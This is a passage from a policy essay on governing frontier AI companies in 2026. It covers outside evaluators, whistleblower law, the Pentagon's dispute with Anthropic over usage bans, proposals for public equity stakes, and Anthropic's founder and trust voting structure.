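Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report copied on HeadTopics. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

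Who pays the evaluators also matters. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. By contrast, Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the evaluation work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful work, but it could lose a valuable partner if it writes a harsh report.

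The public can't always check the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a project separate from the embedded programme, states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details could help other developers speed up too, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable defence, and METR could at least tell readers which conclusions relied on hidden evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, whose six people can examine only a small part of such a large company. None of the reported terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or a release.

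### Legal duties and whistleblowers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and outsiders don't have the evidence to settle it.

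California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The term covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without meaningful supervision or escapes control. The definition would probably not cover a chief executive who used an obedient model to gain political influence.

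The Act protects employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It does not list outside evaluators among those it protects, although other whistleblower laws might apply to them. New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier developers, takes effect in January 2027.

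Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose more, including who uses their internal models, for what purpose and with how much compute. If publishing this information would be dangerous, they want legislators from all major parties to see it instead. They also suggest that AI systems could alert independent bodies if someone asks for help with a coup. These alerts would be useful if employees were too frightened to speak or had lost their jobs to AI, provided the developer could not secretly switch the alerts off.

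### The cost of each extra party

Each organisation with access gives thieves another target. In 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models and later probed its publicly accessible computers, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 6% with six organisations and 87% with 200.

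A developer can cancel a stolen password but cannot recall stolen weights, which is a reason to let most users reach the model through the developer's servers. But the committee investigating Larch needs a model that Larch can't monitor or switch off. Overseers might be able to use a few closely guarded copies on publicly owned computers, without every user being given the weights.

Overseers can also become too close to the companies they watch, or use the model for their own ends. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion. A legislative committee run by the president's party might ignore the president's misuse of AI or investigate only his opponents. Giving the opposition the same access would help prevent this. Evaluators would have one less reason to favor the company if they were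 banned from selling it other services, or being bought by it, during an assessment and for some time afterwards.

Extra approvals also take time. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, a hospital can't wait for three agencies to approve its use of a model to find a fix. Davidson and colleagues warn that rules that greatly reduce productivity are harder to introduce and easier for a leader to remove. Developers could log urgent defensive work for overseers to review afterwards, but require prior approval for slower decisions, such as training a successor or giving a model control of weapons. A leader could still claim that work is urgent to avoid oversight, so any exception would need a short time limit and a record that the leader could not erase.

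## 2026: governments seek a say and a share

A legislature needs a law to inspect an AI company, but a government can also try to influence the company as a customer or part owner. In 2026 the Trump administration tried to make Anthropic change its terms for military customers, and politicians as far apart as Donald Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own part of the leading developers.

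### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the main source for the facts of the dispute that followed, most of which the two sides agree on.

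Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had to rely on the military to obey these bans, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and couldn't alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

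In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new platform and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that legislators did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws. For example, an agency may already be free to collect millions of people's public posts, but until recently it could not read them all.

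On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the military had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the government and its contractors. Alternatively, he might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

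Anthropic refused. The government then took four measures, which two courts have since reviewed:

| Measure | What it demanded | What the courts decided |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive, 27 February | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for agencies that relied on them | A California judge found it unlawful |
| Hegseth's directive, the same day | No military contractor may do any business with Anthropic | The same judge found it unlawful |
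| Designation under a military procurement law | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic from its national security systems | The same judge found it unlawful |
| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | The Pentagon removes Claude and bars contractors from using it in their work for the department | An appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld it |

According to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, the government had never before publicly given an American company this label. Congress wrote the procurement law to guard against sabotage by hostile powers.

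### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which an official finished after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Before the ruling, the government dropped its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the same official emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Other agencies were soon discussing how to use Mythos. Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, because it had wanted to make an example of a critic and had not really feared sabotage. She accepted that the Pentagon could buy its AI from another supplier.

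On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks and might train a later version to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority did not require bad intentions and said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

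Both rulings can formally stand because they interpret different statutes. But the majority's reasoning could also apply to other leading developers, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and could change what the next version refuses. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If training a model to refuse requests is sufficient grounds, the Pentagon could apply the label to almost any AI supplier that displeased it.

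OpenAI's contracts also weaken the Pentagon's case. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says they prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". If that description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it punished Anthropic for keeping. Amodei did not believe it was. In a leaked memo to his staff in February, he called the protections OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater". The two companies' terms might differ in who decides whether a use breaks them, which matters more than the list of banned uses.

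On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, writing that the ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

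For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from its contractors' work for it, but the rest of the federal government may use it. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government had to win only one of the two cases to create serious risks for contractors that rely on Claude.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon had a real grievance. Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memorandum, said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the military would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to the bans. A commander with minutes to respond to an attack would then have to share the decision with an executive whom no voter or soldier can remove. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military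 uses of a system the military depends on. Anthropic said publicly that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond the two bans.

Such a ban gives a company more power when the government has fewer alternatives. Hegseth said in February that he had many other vendors, so Anthropic's refusal meant a delay and some loss of quality. If Anthropic had owned the only superintelligence, the same two sentences in a contract would have given it a veto over national policy. That veto might have been good in this case, but the company could have used the same position to make other demands.

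The government's conduct shows the opposite danger. One of the bans protected Americans from surveillance by their own government, and the government tried to remove that ban by threatening the supplier. The demand for "all lawful uses" is broader than it sounds, because the executive is usually the first to decide what is lawful, and it often does so in secret. Soldiers and officials can resist their rulers, but rulers who replaced them with AI would escape that resistance. A supplier that can refuse restores a little of it. Few companies will refuse if they would lose every customer who also works for the military.

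Congress could take the decision away from both sides by writing the two limits, or different ones, into law. A statute would bind every supplier and the president, and voters could remove the people who wrote it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

### An accord without legal force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Reports by the Associated Press and Forbes describe commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". It doesn't cover developers that didn't sign, including every Chinese developer.

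Trump had said he would choose someone to oversee the accord. Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The announcement by itself gives the task force no new legal power over private companies. Clayton can ask them for information or a delay, but he would need a statute, such as the Defense Production Act, or a term in a government contract to compel them.

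A White House request can still put pressure on the companies, because they saw what happened to Anthropic in February. That kind of pressure is hard to supervise. It would fall most heavily on companies the president dislikes, and they couldn't appeal because there would be no formal rule to challenge.

### Proposals for a public stake

The US government had already begun buying into companies. In 2025 it turned a grant to the chip maker Intel into a 10% stake, which is now worth five times what the government paid, according to *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026). It has since announced shareholding deals with more than two dozen companies. The South African news site Daily Maverick reports that in early June 2026 Trump suggested taking stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and said the taxpayer should be "essentially a partner".

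OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its equity. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) describes this as a way for citizens to share in the profits from AI. OpenAI has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund, which would give all citizens, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth that AI brings.

Sanders wants far more. Under his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, large AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in their own stock. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, take seats on the companies' boards and pay dividends to citizens. The bill was still a proposal in July 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current two-year term ends. If it passed, shareholders would probably sue, since the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property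 it takes. Judges would have to decide whether such a large levy on a few named or easily identified companies was really a tax.

A company can pay such a levy by issuing new shares. If it has *N* shares and the fund is to own a fraction *s*, the company must issue *sN*/(1 − *s*) more. A 5% stake requires one new share for every 19 existing ones. A 50% stake requires one for every existing share, which halves every other owner's percentage. Unless the law exempted it, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that is supposed to benefit all of humanity, would therefore give up half its percentage to a fund for Americans.

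The table values OpenAI at $852 billion, its valuation in its March 2026 funding round, and Anthropic at $2 trillion, roughly its value on the day it listed, according to Andrew Moran. It assumes a U.S. population of 340 million and a fund that pays out 4% of its value each year.

| Stake | Value | Per American | Yearly payment to each American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $125 | $5 |
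| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $1,253 | $50 |
| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.43 trillion | $4,194 | $168 |

These sums are probably too high, because investors would pay less for shares in a company that had just lost half its equity to the government. The payments would also do little for someone who had lost a job to AI. A dividend of $10,000 a year would need a fund of $85 trillion. For a half stake to be worth that much, the two companies would have to be worth $170 trillion, about 60 times their value in the table. Public shareholding is better understood as insurance in case the companies become that valuable than as a source of income in the next few years. Unlike the Windfall Clause, it would not depend on a company keeping a promise once the money arrived.

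### Shares and votes

The same stake can give the public a lot of influence or none. Larch's founder has 10% of the shares and 50.1% of the votes. Suppose Larch issues new shares to a public fund, with either one vote each or no votes:

| What the fund receives | Fund's share of profits | Fund's votes | Founder's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the company, one vote per share | 50% | 35.7% | 32.2% |
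| Half the company, no votes | 50% | None | 50.1% |
| 5% of the company, one vote per share | 5% | 2.8% | 48.7% |
| 5% of the company, no votes | 5% | None | 50.1% |

With half the shares, the fund would be the largest voter but would still need other investors' support to choose the board. In this example, even a small voting stake would end the founder's majority, but only because that majority was so slim. If the fund's shares carried no votes, the public could own half of Larch while the founder still chose every director.

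At OpenAI, ordinary shares would carry even less influence, because the Foundation appoints the directors. This may be why Sanders asks for board seats as well as stock. If the president chose the people in those seats, the bill would move power from a few executives to one politician. An independent board of trustees would be safer, but then trustees whom most people had never heard of would be acting on the public's behalf.

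### What the 69% supported

*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, July 2026) reported a survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling company Verasight, in which 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way.

Different wording could move the survey result much further, as Stanciuc's article acknowledges. People may well like the idea of receiving part of a rich company but think differently when a question mentions pension funds that would lose half their holding. The timing probably raised support too, because technology companies accounted for nearly a third of American layoffs in the first half of 2026 while increasing their spending on AI. The survey is good evidence that a once-fringe idea has become popular, but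 poor evidence of opinion on voting shares, board seats or who should appoint the trustees, since few respondents can have thought about these details.

### One government in three roles

Kalash's main worry about public stakes is that one government would be the company's shareholder, customer and regulator at the same time. For example, a safety regulator might consider a six-month delay to Larch's next model that would cut the company's $1 trillion value by a tenth. A fund with 5% of the company would lose $5 billion, or about $15 for each American. One with 50% would lose $50 billion, or $147 each. A president who had promised voters a dividend would have a reason to pressure the regulator.

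A government's roles as customer and shareholder also conflict. A ministry that owned part of Larch might buy Larch's model even when a rival's was better. If the fund had voting control, the government might win a dispute over contract terms by replacing the directors. Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because the company was independent. If government appointees had controlled its board in February 2026, they could have quietly dropped the two bans, and there would have been no lawsuit.

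Kalash thinks firewalls can prevent most of this. A separate fund would hold the shares, rather than a ministry that regulates, buys or uses AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and it would either take no board seats or fill them with independent people whose role is purely financial. The companies would get no protection from competition law, liability or safety rules, no special treatment in government purchasing, and no promise of a bailout. He warns that companies might otherwise welcome a small public stake as "political insurance" against harsher regulation.

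Norway's oil fund is the best-known model for keeping public shares away from politicians. The central bank manages it under rules from the finance ministry, it invests only abroad, and it may not hold more than 10% of the votes in a listed company. Norwegian ministers therefore don't regulate the companies it owns, and no single company matters much to its value. An American AI fund would have neither protection, because it would own large stakes in a few domestic companies that the same government supervises and buys from.

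Even Norway's separation has limits. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the fund's process for excluding companies on ethical grounds, after the government warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. The fund owned only a small part of each company, but it had come to depend on those shares too much for politicians to risk losing them.

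Alaska has a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend. The state constitution stops politicians from simply spending the fund's principal, but it doesn't protect the dividend. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. The state's supreme court later upheld the veto. The size of the dividend has been a major issue in state elections since 2016. Kalash's firewalls could keep ministers out of a fund's decisions, but they can't stop voters from wanting a larger payment. If the money came from a handful of AI companies, many voters would have a reason to oppose rules that made those companies less profitable.

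### Taxing, owning or taking over

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes every kind of public ownership. He treats even a small government stake as "soft" nationalisation, because he thinks officials who own part of an industry will choose which companies and technical approaches to support. Under government ownership, he expects political judgement to replace competition, which shows what works by letting many firms try different things. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

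This is convincing against a fund with votes and board seats, but less so against one without them. A permanent non-voting stake of 21% in a company's profits is not very different from the existing 21% federal tax on corporate profits, which does not let officials design products. The main difference is timing. A tax brings in little while a company spends everything it earns on data centres, whereas shares rise in value as soon as investors expect future profits. Taxes have the advantage of reaching every profitable business, including ones nobody thought of when Congress wrote the law.

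Wilkins and Tucker support public equity and ask whether the public will get "any meaningful say" in how a few companies change work and public debate. They admit that there was little public debate before the government's recent purchases. The Intel stake has been profitable, but that doesn't show that citizens gained any influence over Intel.

Cavello, the advocate of public AI, doubts that partial ownership would give the public much. Cavello told Mother Jones that relying on it would be "accepting defeat on other forms of regulation" and would leave the public as passengers. The companies' economic future is also uncertain, so the public might end up with shares in a bubble. Cavello would rather require data centres to report on how they operate and have well-staffed agencies enforce the rules, neither of which a non-voting shareholder can demand. But the two approaches can coexist, and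 a dividend would at least compensate people for changes that regulation failed to prevent, so long as the money did not weaken the case for regulating.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take over the companies completely. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says that "oligarchs" cannot be trusted with it. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% but continues to work there. If such estimates are even roughly right, it is strange to leave the decision to people who profit from going ahead. (Ackerman also accuses Anthropic of wanting to let a model kill up to 50 people, because a bill it supports sets that threshold for regulators to block a release. That goes too far, since causing fewer deaths would not become legal.)

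Nationalisation would remove the profit motive and let elected officials decide how fast to proceed. It would also give the executive branch the model weights, the engineers and the power to rewrite every restriction. In February 2026 the administration wanted AI with no contractual limits beyond its own reading of the law, and a private company's refusal was the main obstacle. Nationalisation would remove that obstacle unless Congress first banned the uses it wanted to prevent and gave courts and the opposition the means to check compliance.

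## 2026: stock market listings and the votes of founders and trustees

A stock market listing also lets members of the public own part of an AI company, if they have money to invest. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed on 19 November. Alphabet and Meta have traded publicly for years, while OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy a share of the profits of four of the five main American developers, but ordinary investors don't have enough votes to choose the board at any of the four.

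The reason is that the existing owners set the voting rules before the sale. They can sell much of the profit and keep most of the votes:

| Company | Who holds the votes | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Mostly Elon Musk | In effect, Musk | In practice nobody, unless Musk agrees |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has a majority | In effect, Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
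| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a slim majority | Page and Brin, if they agree | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Anthropic | Its seven founders have 50.1% on general matters | A trust elects four directors, and the founders in effect elect three | The board, most of which the trust can replace |

*Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, contrasts Musk's position at SpaceX with Anthropic's plan to spread power among several executives. Musk and Zuckerberg are also the chief executives of their companies, so neither could be removed from that job without his own votes. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is an employee whom the founders could replace through the board.

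Listing makes a company somewhat more accountable, because it has to publish its accounts and explain its voting rules. At a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, shareholders also need a much smaller stake to sue over how the directors balance their duties, since $2 million in shares is enough once the company is listed.

### A share that never loses its majority

Anthropic has five classes of stock, according to its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells them shares. Financial Express and Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the filing at length, describe them as follows:

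| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F (a single share) | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon, and Anthropic's charitable fund | None, with narrow legal exceptions | Yes |
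| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few special matters | None |

(The letters can mislead. OpenAI's Class N shares give the OpenAI Foundation its control, while Anthropic's Class N shares normally carry no vote at all.)

In an ordinary dual-class company, the founders' share of the votes falls as the company issues new shares. A founder with 10% of the equity and ten votes a share has 52.6% of the votes. If the company doubles its share count by selling one-vote shares to other people, she has 5% of the equity and 34.5% of the votes. Anthropic's founders don't face this problem because the Class F share has about 1.004 votes (0.501/0.499) for every Class A vote, however many Class A votes there are. The founders could sell most of their Class A stock and still outvote everyone else, although a founder who sells too much must leave Founder LLC. Anthropic told investors that the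 structure had no direct precedent among public companies and could make an unwanted merger harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which cites CNBC.

No founder controls the Class F share alone. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that each of the seven has one vote on how to use it and that a majority normally decides, so Dario Amodei needs three of the others. If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the votes of Class A holders. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split three to three on a proposal that Class A holders supported by 60% to 40%, the Class F votes would also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal would pass. The founders therefore have a good reason to settle their differences, since a deadlock leaves the decision to Class A holders.

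The seven founders also each have between 241 million and 245 million shares of Class A stock, including some options. A founder who disagrees with Founder LLC's decision can still vote these shares against it.

### The trust from 2023 to the listing

The founders' 50.1% counts in elections for only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Straits Times names two of them as Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four.

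The documents for Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, included an early version of the trust, which was then called a committee. In 2023 Anthropic created the Class T stock and announced the present design. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status allows directors to consider people other than shareholders but gives them little incentive to do so. The trust was meant to supply that incentive by having people with no financial stake in the company choose most of its directors.

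At first the trust chose one of Anthropic's five directors. It was to choose two and then three as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, and it would have a majority within four years regardless. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The trust was meant for extreme events, such as a choice between being first to market and testing a model for catastrophic risks.

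Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their colleagues and successors for one-year terms. They must first consult the company's directors and chief executive, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. All three were Anthropic's outside lawyers and helped design the trust, so their account is well informed but hardly neutral. They add that trustees may request any information reasonably suited to their task, though the company can withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' secrets.

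The trust was slow to use even the power it had. Of the first five trustees, Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024. Christiano has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, complained that the trust had replaced neither and had left a board seat empty. By the time of the listing, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chaired the trust. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

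### Who can overrule the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. Until the trust gained its majority on the board, the trustees and directors could also agree on one. Finally, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers call this last route a failsafe against the trustees, and the supermajority it required grew over time.

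Under the charter that applied before the listing, shareholders could change the trust's rights from a year after its powers had fully phased in. AI Lab Watch found that they could do this with 85% of all general votes, excluding Class T shares. Alternatively, they could do it with at least half of the first preferred shares Anthropic had sold, 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred shares and, according to Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that relies partly on automated checks, 75% of the founders' voting common stock. At least 75% of the board also had to approve.

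If the same rules applied to the listed company, and Class F counted towards the 85%, nobody could overrule the trust without the founders, because everyone else has only 49.9% of the votes. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own. They would also need six of the seven directors, so any two directors chosen by the trust could block the change if they were willing to defy the founders.

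Mowshowitz thinks the new structure makes it easier for the founders to overrule the trust, because they can do so with the employees' votes. He expects the founders to largely run Anthropic for as long as they stay. Class E shares give employees votes only on special matters, and employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust's independence depends on whether the staff would side with the founders against it.

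OpenAI's staff, many of whom had money at stake, backed Altman against the board in 2023. Anthropic's Class E voters have given away some of their stock, so money should influence them somewhat less. But they were hired by the founders, work for them and may never have met a trustee.

Outsiders have found it hard to judge any of this. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected early on that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked. As late as October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that unpublished documents governed the trust, according to *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* on the Swedish site Dagens PS.

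### Two disputes over a release

Suppose the founders want to release a new model that the trustees think is unsafe. The trustees cannot order the company to withhold it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO* points out that they cannot dismiss Dario Amodei either. They would also have to learn of the danger first, and they might have to ask about it. The charter entitles them to advance notice of some major board actions, but a model release may not be one of them.

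They would then urge their four directors to stop the release. If a director refused, the trustees could use the Class T share to remove that director and elect someone else. Four votes are a majority on a board of seven, so the trust's directors could order a halt. If Amodei ignored the order, they could replace him, unless the bylaws require a larger majority. The founders' 50.1% would not help them at this stage, because Class F has no vote on the trust's directors.

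The trust would therefore prevail at first through its Class T powers. The founders could then ask shareholders and employees to change those powers. A listed company usually needs weeks to organise such a vote, while a board can meet the same day. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders could eventually win, but the trust would have gained time for more tests and made the dispute public.

The founders' other response would be to threaten to leave. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* (2024) reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, recalled telling worried investors and customers that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (2023) that she could see it happening there too.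 Hadfield seems right, because no voting rule can make seven founders and their staff work for a replacement. Anthropic's directors do have a duty to consider shareholders, which might stop them from acting rashly.

Suppose the founders want to hold back a profitable model and the other shareholders want the company to sell it. The founders who run the company can decline to release it, since Delaware law doesn't let shareholders give orders to managers. Shareholders could try to replace the three directors they help elect, but the Class F share would defeat them even if every Class A vote went against the founders. They could also sue, but the founders would win because the public benefit statute allows Anthropic to sacrifice financial performance for its mission, and the company warned in its prospectus that it might.

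However, the founders would need the trust not to oppose them. If the trust's four directors agreed with the shareholders, they could outvote the founders' three and order the release. They might do so, because the trust's purpose requires it to weigh shareholders' financial interests along with the public's.

In both disputes, the side that wants to wait would probably win at first. But if the founders and the trustees both want to release a dangerous model, only a court or a government could stop them. Customers and the rest of the public have no vote, and the shareholders have too few votes to block the release.

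### When the founders leave

A founder loses a place in Founder LLC by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause", which normally means serious misconduct. If fewer than three founders or approved successors remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, Libnanews reports. The founders' majority would therefore end about a year and a half after membership fell below three, and the employees' Class E shares would expire at the same time.

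Ordinary shareholders would then hold most of the votes on three directors and on general matters, while the trust would keep its four seats. But the board would be split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL (2026). Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes hostile takeovers and quick changes of directors harder.

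The trust would become more important, since any remaining founders would have lost their majority. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the Class T share passes to someone who doesn't support its mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the new holder could choose directors who interpreted them loosely.

### What insulation from investors protects

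Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that shareholders may push an AI company to move too fast. The company told investors that it had restricted Mythos Preview for safety reasons and had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computers for research and safety. A hostile investor with 51% of an ordinary company could reverse such choices within months. Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with computing and compete with it, can't use their shares to reverse them because their Class N shares carry no votes.

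But shareholders sometimes want more caution than founders do. For years, activist shareholders at Meta tried to raise child safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns over children's safety. Zuckerberg's votes had protected him from investors whose concerns turned out to be valid. The same kind of protection would insulate Anthropic's founders from a shareholder who thought they were taking too many risks.

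Voting rules also don't relieve financial pressure. Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. In June 2026 the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover those payments for two or three years if it earned nothing. The founders and trustees can delay one model, but whoever had the votes would find it much harder to stop selling new models altogether. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow its progress unilaterally.

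Anthropic has done more to share its profits than its voting power. Its founders have pledged 80% of their stock to charity, and the company announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Dagens PS valued that stake at $48 billion, based on a funding round in May. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and the shares in it carry no votes, so the people it helps will gain no influence over the company.

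Those who do have influence mostly choose one another. The founders chose the first board, that board's successors picked the first trustees, and the trustees now pick new trustees after consulting the directors and the chief executive. The trust was designed to be independent of management, but because it can elect a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some independence rules. Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its top managers, on the committee for board nominations and governance, where the usual rules would not allow her to serve.

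### A century of companies owned by foundations

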